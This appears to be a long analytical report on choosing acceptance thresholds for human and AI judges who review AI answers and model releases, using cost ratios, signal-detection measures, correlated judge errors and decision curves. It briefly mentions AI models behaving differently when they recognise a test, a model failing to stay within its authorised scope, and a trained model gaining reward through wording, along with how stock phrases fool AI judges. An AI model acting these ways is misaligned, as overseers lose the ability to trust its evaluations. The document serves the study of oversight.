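The single-threshold formula also applies to releasing a model, but its inputs are much harder to obtain. If releasing an unacceptable model does 50 times as much harm as withholding an acceptable one, the developer should be at least 98% sure the model is acceptable before releasing it. A developer can check whether answers rated 98% likely to be correct are correct that often, but no developer has released enough comparable models to check a 98% judgement about a release.

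The rate at which a set of release tests passes unacceptable models is uncertain. Measuring it requires models already known to be unacceptable. If the tests caught all of 10 such models, their false acceptance rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, even if the 10 were independent and resembled the new model. Models that share training data and methods provide less evidence than their number suggests.

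Adding tests helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose a developer starts out 80% sure that a model is acceptable, and each test passes 95% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. One pass raises the probability to 95%. A second pass raises it to 98.9% if the tests err independently, which is enough to justify release when a false acceptance costs 50 times as much as a false rejection. If both tests miss exactly the same problems, the probability stays at 95% and the developer should not release the model.

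Iyengar's data show that AI judges' errors can be strongly correlated. Eight language models judged answers to competition mathematics problems and on average accepted about half of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with about 15% if the judges' errors had been independent. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges raised the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut false acceptances by a quarter, so a developer has to measure whether extra judges help. These were verdicts on single answers, but release tests that rely on the same kind of judge could share errors in the same way.

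Another problem arises when a developer keeps revising a model until it passes the same tests, because each unacceptable revision is another chance for a wrong approval. If one revision in five is acceptable, 19% of all revisions are acceptable and pass the tests above, while 16% are unacceptable and pass anyway, so only 54% of the models that pass are acceptable. That share could be lower if the developer uses the test results to guide training, since the revisions may then get better at passing without becoming safer. Keeping some tests out of development and using them once, just before release, reduces this risk.

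The two errors also differ in how far the developer can undo them. Further testing can reverse a false rejection, so that the only cost is the delay. After a false acceptance, a developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot undo harm already done or recall published weights. Waiting for more evidence is therefore a form of deferral. If a delay costs a tenth as much as withholding an acceptable model for good, and the further tests are reliable, the two-threshold formula raises the requirement for immediate release from 98% to 99.8%. A trial with a small group of users can supply some of the extra evidence while limiting the harm from a mistake.

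OpenAI faced this kind of decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That finding is evidence about the model, but it doesn't give the tests' error rates. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved acceptably in use, the decision was a false rejection, and shelving the model removes the most direct way to check. Over many such decisions, a developer who learned only from visible mistakes would tend to become too strict, because harmful releases would come to light while most mistaken refusals went unnoticed.

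Drug regulators have faced a similar trade-off for longer. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate the error rates that minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They estimate these harms using US data on death and disability. The conventional trial lets 2.5% of ineffective drugs pass. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, they find that the best rate is around 25%, because patients lose so much when an effective drug is rejected. For prostate cancer it is a little over 1%. A single limit for all diseases is therefore too strict for some and too lenient for others.

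The calculation depends on conditions that AI releases lack. A drug trial assigns patients to treatment at random, so statisticians can work out how often an ineffective drug would pass by chance. Nobody can do this for a set of safety tests, where the main danger is a harmful behaviour that none of the tests elicits. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same outside a trial. The harm from a drug falls mostly on the patients who take it, and records of earlier drugs help to estimate its size. A released model can harm people who never use it, and there may be no precedent for estimating the harm from the worst outcomes.

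A developer can still borrow the practice of setting a different limit for each use. Giving vetted researchers access to a coding model exposes fewer people to its mistakes than letting it act unsupervised on customers' systems. If both uses bring similar benefits, the second should require stronger evidence. The developer can also state the harms it assumes for each use so that outsiders can challenge those assumptions.

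## Moving a human or AI judge to the chosen threshold

A program can apply any threshold the developer calculates, but the developer has to get people and language models to shift the thresholds they already use. They may shift too little, or judge less accurately as a result.

### Checking whether a judge has moved

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a judge with a d′ of 2 treats both errors as equally serious. It accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones. The developer then decides that a false acceptance costs 10 times as much as a false rejection, tells the judge so, and tests it again on the same labelled answers. The table gives four results that the second test might have:

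| Second test | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Implied cost ratio | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reaches the target | 44% | 1.6% | 2.0 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Judge ignores the costs | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Judge moves part of the way | 78% | 11% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| Judge loses discrimination | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.20 |

The judge that moves only part of the way to the chosen threshold is stricter, as intended, but its cost is still higher than the 0.50 cost of rejecting every answer unread. Comparing its implied cost ratio with the intended one shows how far short of the threshold it is.

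In the last row, both error rates have risen. A threshold change alone cannot raise both, so the new instructions have reduced the judge's discrimination. Discrimination can also fall when only one rate rises. For example, a judge that accepted 50% of correct answers and 14% of wrong ones after the change would have slightly fewer false acceptances than before, but its d′ would be only 1.1. If the two bell curves have different widths, d′ can change along a single ROC curve, so it is safer to check whether the new pair of rates still lies on the judge's old ROC curve.

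The developer can also compare individual verdicts under the old and new instructions. Raising a cut-off on fixed scores can only turn acceptances into rejections. People and language models are less consistent, so the developer should run the old instructions twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. If the new instructions turn many more rejections into acceptances than the repeat run did, the judge is probably weighing the evidence differently as well as requiring more of it.

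### How far people move when costs are unequal

Psychologists have studied threshold placement by asking people to sort ambiguous items into two categories, then changing how common each category is or how much each correct answer pays. *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization* (Maddox, 2002) reviews a series of these experiments. People set nearly optimal thresholds when one category is more common than the other, but they fall short of the best threshold when the payoffs differ, even if the best threshold is the same in both cases.

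One likely reason is that people want to be right as well as to earn the most. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold is right 69% of the time. If wrong answers become three times as common as correct ones, moving to the best threshold raises accuracy to 78%. If correct and wrong answers stay equally common but a false acceptance carries three times the penalty of a false rejection, the best threshold is the same, but moving to it lowers accuracy to 61%. The reviewer then has to be wrong more often, which is uncomfortable and may look bad on a performance report that counts only correct verdicts.

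People may also stop early because the last part of the move saves little. In the example with unequal costs, going halfway to the best threshold achieves about 80% of the possible saving. Stopping there adds more cost when the cost ratio is high. For a judge with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 10, the cost is 27% higher at the halfway threshold than at the best one.

Larger samples show the same shortfall. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, roughly 200 people took part in each condition. They shifted their thresholds when cues changed either what they expected to see or the rewards, but in every condition they shifted them too little to earn the most they could.

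These shifts seem not to change perception, which matters to a developer who wants to move a reviewer's threshold without making the reviewer less discerning. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* describes an experiment in which people either judged whether a line was shorter or longer than a reference, or reproduced the line's length. Changing the base rates or the payoffs biased the classifications but not the reproduced lengths, while a visual illusion biased both.

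A verbal standard of evidence can also shift people's thresholds. In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, participants required stronger evidence when told to decide "beyond a reasonable doubt" than when told to go by the preponderance of the evidence. This held for legal cases, everyday decisions and a task with moving dots. But such phrases only establish which threshold is higher, so a developer who needs 91% certainty can't assume that "beyond a reasonable doubt" produces it.

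It is therefore better for the developer to make part of the adjustment. The developer can ask the reviewer for a confidence grade and choose the cut-off, as with an AI judge's graded verdicts. If the reviewer has to give a simple accept-or-reject verdict, the developer can measure the cost ratio implied by the reviewer's decisions and state a stronger ratio until the measured one matches the intended one.

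### When mistakes become rare

A reviewer's threshold can also drift without any change in instructions. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching images become "disturbingly" inaccurate when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Reviewing answers from an AI model that is usually right is a similar task. The rare target is a wrong answer, and missing it is a false acceptance.

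Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the later session. The images were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference.

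*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 times the standard deviation between people. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets changed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The shift was similar for professionals and novices. The true average shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

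The shift has a rational basis, since a higher base rate of correct answers calls for a lower threshold, but it becomes harmful when a false acceptance costs much more than a false rejection. If 90% of answers are correct and a false acceptance costs 10 times as much as a false rejection, the effects of the base rate and the costs on the threshold almost cancel, and a judge with a d′ of 2 should accept 83% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. A reviewer who adjusted fully to the base rate and ignored the costs would accept 98% and 54%, raising the average cost per answer from 0.30 to 0.56 times the cost of a false rejection. Rewarding people more for finding rare targets only partly offsets the shift. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

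Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way when people sort borderline items one at a time. As clear examples of a category become rare, people begin to include milder ones. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error and never learns the outcome might start to reject work for trivial flaws. The direction of the shift depends on the task and the feedback, so the developer has to measure it.

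Most attempts to reduce misses have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. It also raised false alarms, which is a drawback in medical screening, but a developer who wants a stricter reviewer accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

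The equivalent in AI oversight is to plant known wrong answers in the reviewer's queue and reveal them after the verdict. The planted answers need to include the kinds of error that matter most. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, adding trials with known targets and feedback throughout the task reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared in those trials. Planting arithmetic errors may therefore do little to help a reviewer catch an invented citation. Planted answers also provide the labelled sample for measuring the false acceptance rate in normal work. A separate test with many wrong answers would probably understate that rate.

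Some misses may have nothing to do with the threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A threshold shift alone would not easily explain such misses, because an inattentive reviewer has less evidence to apply any threshold to. The developer can correct the threshold if false rejections fall as false acceptances rise, but if false acceptances rise alone, shorter sessions or fewer answers per reviewer may help more.

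### How AI assistance moves a reviewer

Many reviewers now work with an AI assistant, and its design can shift their threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a proposed theme was present in each set. Some people worked alone. Others received a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. They saw the recommendation by itself, with an explanation, or with tools to explore other interpretations. A final group had the tools and the evidence but no recommendation.

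Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. People working alone were strict, with a threshold 1.16 standard deviations above neutral. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The group with tools but no recommendation had a threshold close to that of people working alone. Greater knowledge of the task improved discrimination but had no effect on the threshold.

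For a judge with a d′ of 2, the largest of these shifts would raise the share of genuine themes accepted from 44% to 57% and the share of false ones from 1.5% to 3.4%. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and recommend designs that keep the reviewer's own standard stable. Whether the bias does harm depends on the costs of the two errors. If both were equally serious and half the themes were genuine, people working alone were far too strict, and the recommendations moved them towards the best threshold. A developer worried about false acceptances would want a stricter threshold and could withhold the recommendation. Withholding it would make only a small correction, because a judge with a d′ of 2 has to move by 1.15 when the cost ratio rises from 1 to 10. It also takes time, since people given only the tools spent 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

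Each person judged only 20 sets of words, so estimates of d′ were imprecise and the experiment could have missed a modest difference in discrimination. The evidence that thresholds moved is therefore stronger than the evidence that discrimination stayed the same.

### Setting a cut-off on an AI judge's score

An AI judge that produces a score is the easiest to move. The developer can use labelled answers to find the cut-off whose errors do the least total harm, then apply it to the judge's scores. This doesn't change the scores, so the judge remains just as good at telling good answers from bad ones.

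Moving the cut-off works only if the judge's scores are spread out. Suppose a judge gives scores of 99% or more to 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and scores of 1% or less to all the others. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 91% then changes no verdicts. A developer can spot this problem by counting the labelled answers that score between the old cut-off and the new one.

Bunched scores can also hide differences between answers that the judge might have been able to detect. If the developer needs to keep false acceptances to 5%, it can only do so with this judge by accepting a random quarter of the top-scoring answers, which lets through 17.5% of correct answers. A judge with the same error rates at its usual threshold, but whose scores follow two bell curves, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, could accept 39% of correct answers within the same limit. Asking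 for a finer grade or averaging the scores from several differently worded questions may separate the tied answers. The developer should check on labelled answers that the finer scores are informative, because a judge's scores can spread out without getting any better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Telling an AI judge the costs

When judges return only a verdict, the developer may try to move their threshold by telling them that accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one. To apply this properly, a judge would have to work out that it should accept only answers that are at least 91% likely to be correct, and then estimate that probability for each answer. It may instead treat the statement as a general request to be careful. People understand such statements but still adjust their thresholds too little, so a developer has no reason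 to assume that a language model will land on the right one.

To test whether the judge responds to the stated cost ratio, the developer can run it on the same labelled answers with ratios of 1, 3, 10 and 30, and calculate the implied ratio each time. The share of wrong answers accepted should fall at every step, and the implied ratios should rise roughly in line with the stated ones. The developer then reverses the costs, so that a false rejection is ten times as bad as a false acceptance, and the judge should become more lenient. If it becomes stricter under both versions, it is reacting to the mention of serious consequences and not to which error causes them.

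If the implied ratio rises steadily but too slowly, the developer can adjust the stated ratio until the measured error rates are right, regardless of what number that puts in the prompt. If the implied ratio changes erratically, or if d′ falls, it is better to ask the judge for a probability and apply the costs separately, so that the judge only has to assess the answer.

### Requiring several judges to agree

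A developer can also make a decision stricter by asking several judges and requiring more of them to accept. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must accept, the false acceptance rate falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the false rejection rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The last column gives the cost per answer when 70% of answers are correct and the cost ratio is 10.

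| Rule for acceptance | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Any of the three accepts | 48.8% | 0.1% | 1.46 |
| At least two accept | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.33 |
| All three accept | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.21 |

Changing the number of votes required to accept moves the threshold, but only in large jumps. Independent votes also add evidence, so requiring two of three lowers both error rates compared with a single judge. Requiring all three votes instead of two is worthwhile here if a false acceptance is more than about 5.9 times as bad as a false rejection.

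Real AI judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes:

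effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give only about 2.6 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member clearly beat the panel. Some pairs are ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found that such shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

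Suppose the three judges in the example give one shared verdict in 39.1% of cases and vote independently in the rest, which produces the correlation that Kohli measured. The false acceptance rate under unanimity is then 0.391 × 20% + 0.609 × 0.8%, or 8.3%, about ten times the rate for independent judges. The false rejection rate falls from 27.1% to 20.4%, because judges who share a verdict are also more likely to all accept correct work. Adding six more judges and requiring all nine to accept lowers the false acceptance rate only to 7.8% and raises the false rejection rate to 41%.

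The cost of the three-judge rule rises from 0.21 to 0.39. If its scores follow two bell curves, one of these judges alone could reach 0.37 by raising its cut-off until it accepted 65% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. With this much correlation, a developer who can adjust one judge's cut-off may gain nothing by adding two more judges. Real errors won't follow the shared-verdict pattern exactly, so the developer should count how often all the judges accept the same wrong answer in a labelled sample rather than rely on either calculation.

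Newer and more accurate judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes counted for only 1.41 independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the errors of frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

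Mixing strong and weak models added more effective votes. Adding five small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to six frontier models raised the number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, because the small models were much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be. Near-copies of one model are the least useful addition; a second judge that differed from an existing one only in the random seed of its training added 0.11 effective votes.

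Both studies asked judges to choose between fixed options, so the correlations may differ when judges accept or reject single answers. The eight judges that Iyengar tested on mathematics made that kind of decision, and they too accepted the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance.

### Changing what the judge sees

A solver's defence and long accounts of an assistant's checks both shifted AI judges' thresholds in the experiments described earlier. These effects are large, but a developer can't tune them. No length of explanation corresponds to a cost ratio of 10, and adding an explanation or defence can also affect the judge's discrimination.

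Removing misleading material is still worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi report that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution behind it, raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for the judge Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. No sensible cost ratio justifies accepting an answer that contains no solution, so a program can throw out empty answers and strip stock openings before the judge reads anything. They also describe a study in which a model was trained with GRPO against a program that scores the steps of a solution. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain evidently came from wording. Rephrasing answers before judging them could remove some of that influence, provided it doesn't also remove or repair the mistakes.

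Adding evidence can also help, as naming the restaurant in each review excerpt did. A developer should decide what the judge will see before setting the cut-off, because a cut-off chosen for the old display can be badly wrong for the new one.

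## Comparing judges when the cost ratio is uncertain

A developer choosing between two judges, or between two ways of presenting the same answers to one judge, rarely knows exactly how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. A rough estimate is often enough, because the better choice changes at a single cost ratio, and the developer only needs to know whether the actual ratio is above or below it.

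### The break-even ratio

Suppose a judge reads answers in one of two formats. With format A, it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. With format B, it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of the answers are correct, the judge is more accurate with format B (85%) than with format A (80%).

Let r be the cost ratio. Measured in false rejections, each format costs this much per answer:

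cost = (1 − b) × FA × r + b × FR

Setting the two costs equal and solving for r gives the break-even ratio:

break-even ratio = [b × (FR of A − FR of B)] / [(1 − b) × (FA of B − FA of A)]

If half of the answers are correct, the break-even cost ratio is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.1) = 2. In 1,000 answers, format A produces 50 fewer false acceptances and 100 more false rejections than the other format, so it is better when a false acceptance costs more than twice as much as a false rejection. If 70% of answers are correct, format A produces 30 fewer false acceptances and 140 more false rejections, and the break-even ratio rises to about 4.7. A format with lower rates of both errors is better at any cost ratio.

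The chosen format also has to beat accepting everything and rejecting everything. The same formula gives those limits:

| Share of answers correct | Accept everything | Use format B | Use format A | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | r below 0.13 | 0.13 to 2 | 2 to 7 | above 7 |
| 70% | r below 0.29 | 0.29 to 4.7 | 4.7 to 16 | above 16 |
| 90% | r below 1.1 | 1.1 to 18 | 18 to 63 | above 63 |

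A developer whose model is right 70% of the time, and who puts the cost ratio between 5 and 15, should use format A wherever the ratio falls in that range. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same developer should use format B.

The range may also include the break-even ratio. At a base rate of 70%, format A's average cost per answer is 0.08 higher than B's when the ratio is 2, and 0.16 lower when it is 10. A developer who thinks any ratio from 2 to 10 is possible therefore risks less by choosing A.

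If the developer can attach probabilities to the ratios, only the average ratio matters, because each format's cost rises in a straight line with r. Suppose 2, 4 and 15 are equally likely. The average is 7, so A is the better choice, although B would be cheaper at two of the three ratios. A small chance that false acceptances are extremely harmful can decide the matter in the same way. (This assumes that the cost of a false rejection is known. If it isn't, the developer should average the two costs separately and then divide.)

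### The cost of a detailed account

Chen and colleagues make this calculation for their restaurant experiment. They take 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, which overseers review using excerpts that omit the restaurants' names. With no account of the assistant's work, the overseers' error rates give 7 false acceptances and 195 false rejections. With a detailed account, the error rates give no false acceptances and 300 false rejections. If each error costs one unit, the account raises the total cost from 202 to 300. The account prevents 7 false acceptances but adds 105 false rejections, so the total costs are equal when a false acceptance costs 15 times as much as a false rejection.

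That figure assumes that half the recommendations are correct. If 90% were correct, the account would prevent 1.4 false acceptances and add 189 false rejections, so the break-even ratio would be 135.

The break-even ratio also depends on only four missed mistakes. If the account didn't affect detection, and each miss was equally likely to occur with or without it, all four would occur without it one time in 16. The data therefore don't rule out that the account prevents no false acceptances, in which case no cost ratio would justify it. If the overseers had missed eight mistakes instead of four, the break-even ratio would have been about 7.5.

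Pooling the results also hides a difference between the overseers. The most elaborate account breaks even at a cost ratio of about 4 for Gemma, which made three of the four misses, but it only added false rejections for Qwen, which made no misses.

Naming the restaurant in each excerpt was a better change. The published detection rates imply that, with names and no account, the overseers caught every planted mistake, and names reduced false rejections for every overseer. A developer can adopt such a change without estimating the cost ratio.

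Break-even ratios are often imprecise because the formula divides by a difference between two error rates. Suppose an evaluator tests formats A and B on separate sets of 100 wrong answers. The difference of 10 percentage points between their false acceptance rates then has a 95% margin of error of almost 10 points. Even if the false rejection rates and the 50% base rate were known exactly, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 100. With 1,000 wrong answers for each format, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 2.9.

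Testing both formats on the same answers usually helps. If every wrong answer accepted in format A is also accepted in format B, 100 shared answers give a range of about 1.3 to 4.9.

### The ROC convex hull

Comparing every pair of judges is tedious when there are many. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett eliminate the judges that can't be the best choice at any cost ratio or base rate. They mark each judge as a point on an ROC plot, add the corner points for rejecting everything and accepting everything, and find the convex hull. Its upper edge looks like a string stretched tightly over the highest points, and they eliminate any judge below that edge.

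The puzzle experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows how this can overturn a pairwise comparison. When Claude Opus 4.5 read only the solution, it accepted 40% of wrong solutions and 65% of correct ones. After a full debate, it accepted 47% of wrong solutions and 99% of correct ones. Judging from the solution alone is never the best option, because using the debate costs less below a cost ratio of about 7 and rejecting every solution costs less above 2.5. Above 3.2, rejecting every solution also costs less than using the debate. It is therefore the best option for a developer very worried about false acceptances, although comparing only the two ways of judging would suggest leaving out the debate.

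On the plot, the bare solution lies below the line from "reject everything" to the debate. A developer could reach a point directly above it by following the verdict after a debate 85% of the time and rejecting the solution otherwise. That policy also accepts 40% of wrong solutions, but it accepts 84% of correct ones instead of 65%. (The rates come from only 119 solutions, so the exact ratios are uncertain.)

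Randomly mixing two judges can also reduce false rejections when false acceptances are capped. If the false acceptance rate may not exceed 15%, format B cannot be used alone, and format A rejects 30% of correct answers. Using each format for a random half of the answers gives a false acceptance rate of 15% and a false rejection rate of 20%. If the aim is instead to minimise expected cost, mixing two judges is never better than using only the one with the lower expected cost.

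A judge at a corner of the string is best when the likelihood ratio required by the costs and base rate falls between the string's slopes on either side of that corner. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which the cases to be caught are outnumbered five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The required ratio is then between 0.2 and 0.5. One classifier is best over that whole range, so better cost estimates would only fine-tune its threshold. For required ratios between 0.5 and 3, three different classifiers are each best in part of the range.

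Such disagreements are common. Provost and Fawcett cite a comparison of six learning methods on six medical datasets, in which no method was best throughout on any dataset. In their own comparison on ten other datasets, only one dataset had a method that was best throughout.

The method assumes that the measured rates are accurate. With many judges and small samples, some judges will lie on the hull by luck, so the developer should retest the chosen judge on new answers. The method also assumes that all false acceptances are equally harmful. Provost and Fawcett suggest counting more harmful cases more than once, so a missed security hole could count as much as 50 missed spelling mistakes.

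### Cost curves

The hull identifies the best judge, but it is hard to read from the plot how much better that judge is. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put the cost on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio into one number between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − b) × r / [(1 − b) × r + b]

This is the share of the total cost that would come from false acceptances if the judge got every answer wrong. The vertical axis shows the judge's cost as a fraction of that total:

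normalised cost = FA × x + FR × (1 − x)

Each judge at a fixed threshold is plotted as a straight line from its false rejection rate on the left to its false acceptance rate on the right. Format A's line falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and format B's rises from 0.10 to 0.20. They cross at x = 2/3, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 2 when half of the answers are correct and 4.7 when 70% are. The vertical gap between the lines shows how much the better format saves.

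The two diagonals show the cost of rejecting everything and of accepting everything, so a reader can see where a judge is worse than no judge. Drummond and Holte show how easily researchers overlook this comparison. They approximately reproduced a published experiment that compared ways to train a classifier at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. At ratios of 5 and 10, the classifiers did worse than assigning every case to the same class.

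The scaling can mislead a developer who averages over uncertain ratios, because normalising divides by the largest possible cost at each ratio and so gives less weight to the case in which errors do more harm. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the cost ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Format A costs 0.275 per answer on average and format B costs 0.30, so A is better. The normalised costs average 0.17 for A and 0.165 for B, which wrongly favours B. Cost curves are reliable for comparing judges at any one ratio, but averaging over several ratios requires unscaled costs.

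### Net benefit

Medical researchers commonly use net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a judge, it is:

net benefit = b × (1 − FR) − (1 − b) × FA × r

Net benefit is the share of answers that are correct and accepted, minus r times the share that are wrong and accepted, where r is the cost ratio. At a base rate of 70% and a cost ratio of 10, format A has a net benefit of 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19, the same as a judge that accepts 19 correct answers and no wrong ones out of every 100 it sees. Format B's net benefit is 0.03, and rejecting everything scores zero. Net benefit equals the base rate minus the expected cost, so both measures rank judges in the same order.

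A decision curve plots net benefit against the probability at which someone would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this probability from the costs of the two errors. This probability is the same as the acceptance threshold derived earlier.

People may find that probability easier to state than a cost ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would perform at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. For this doctor, missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer could ask reviewers how many wrong answers they would tolerate in a batch of equally convincing answers. A reviewer who would release the batch with at most one wrong answer in 20 has a cost ratio of 19.

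Vickers and colleagues advise agreeing on the reasonable range of thresholds before looking at the curves, because people may otherwise pick the range in which their preferred test does best. If one test is best across the whole range, they recommend it. If different tests are best in different parts of the range, they would usually call a test's benefit unproven or limit it to people with particular preferences. A developer who has to choose a judge before there is proof can use the average cost ratio instead.

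They also argue that statistical significance should not decide the choice. Someone choosing between two bus routes that averaged 30 and 35 minutes on past trips should take the faster one, even if the difference isn't significant. This is sound advice when a developer must choose a judge now. If the developer can still label more answers, doing so may be worthwhile when the interval is wide.

A decision curve applies each threshold to a judge's stated probabilities, so poor calibration lowers the judge's score. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and so did worse than biopsying every man with a raised test result. Recalibrating a judge's probabilities before drawing the curve gives a fairer comparison.

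### Why one summary score can mislead

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not depend on the base rate or the threshold, so it can be used when the costs are unknown, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

An example from Provost and Fawcett shows the difficulty. Two judges rank 100 answers, 50 of which are correct. The first recognises 20 of the correct answers with certainty and ranks them at the top. The second recognises 20 of the wrong answers and ranks them at the bottom. Each orders the other 80 at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70, but their ROC curves cross.

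At a cost ratio of 10, the judge that recognises correct answers should accept only the 20 it recognises, at a cost of 0.30 per answer. The judge that recognises wrong answers is useless at that ratio. The 80 answers it cannot tell apart include 30 wrong ones, so it should reject every answer, at a cost of 0.50 per answer. If it could recognise 30 wrong answers instead of 20, its AUC would rise to 0.80, but it would still be useless at that ratio. Drummond and Holte quote the statisticians Adams and Hand, who call such an average "worthless" when the true ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing.

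Scores calculated at a single threshold have a different flaw, since each fixes a cost ratio without stating it. The ratio that F1 implies depends on which answers count as positive and on the score itself, written F here:

| Score used to rank judges | Cost ratio it implies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | b/(1 − b) | 9 when 90% of answers are correct |
| F1, correct answers as positive | F/(2 − F), below 1 | 0.67 when F1 is 0.8 |
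| F1, wrong answers as positive | (2 − F)/F, above 1 | 1.5 when F1 is 0.8 |

The F1 ratios apply to small changes around a given score. Each is the number of extra errors of one kind that would cancel out one fewer error of the other. Relabelling which answers are positive can therefore change which judge scores higher, even though the verdicts stay the same. The ratios also change as judges improve. With wrong answers as the positive class, one false acceptance counts as much as three false rejections at an F1 of 0.5, but only 1.2 at 0.9.

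In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index, so both measures rank judges identically. In one of their examples, two judges check 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A misses 20 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses. Judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call B the wrong choice.

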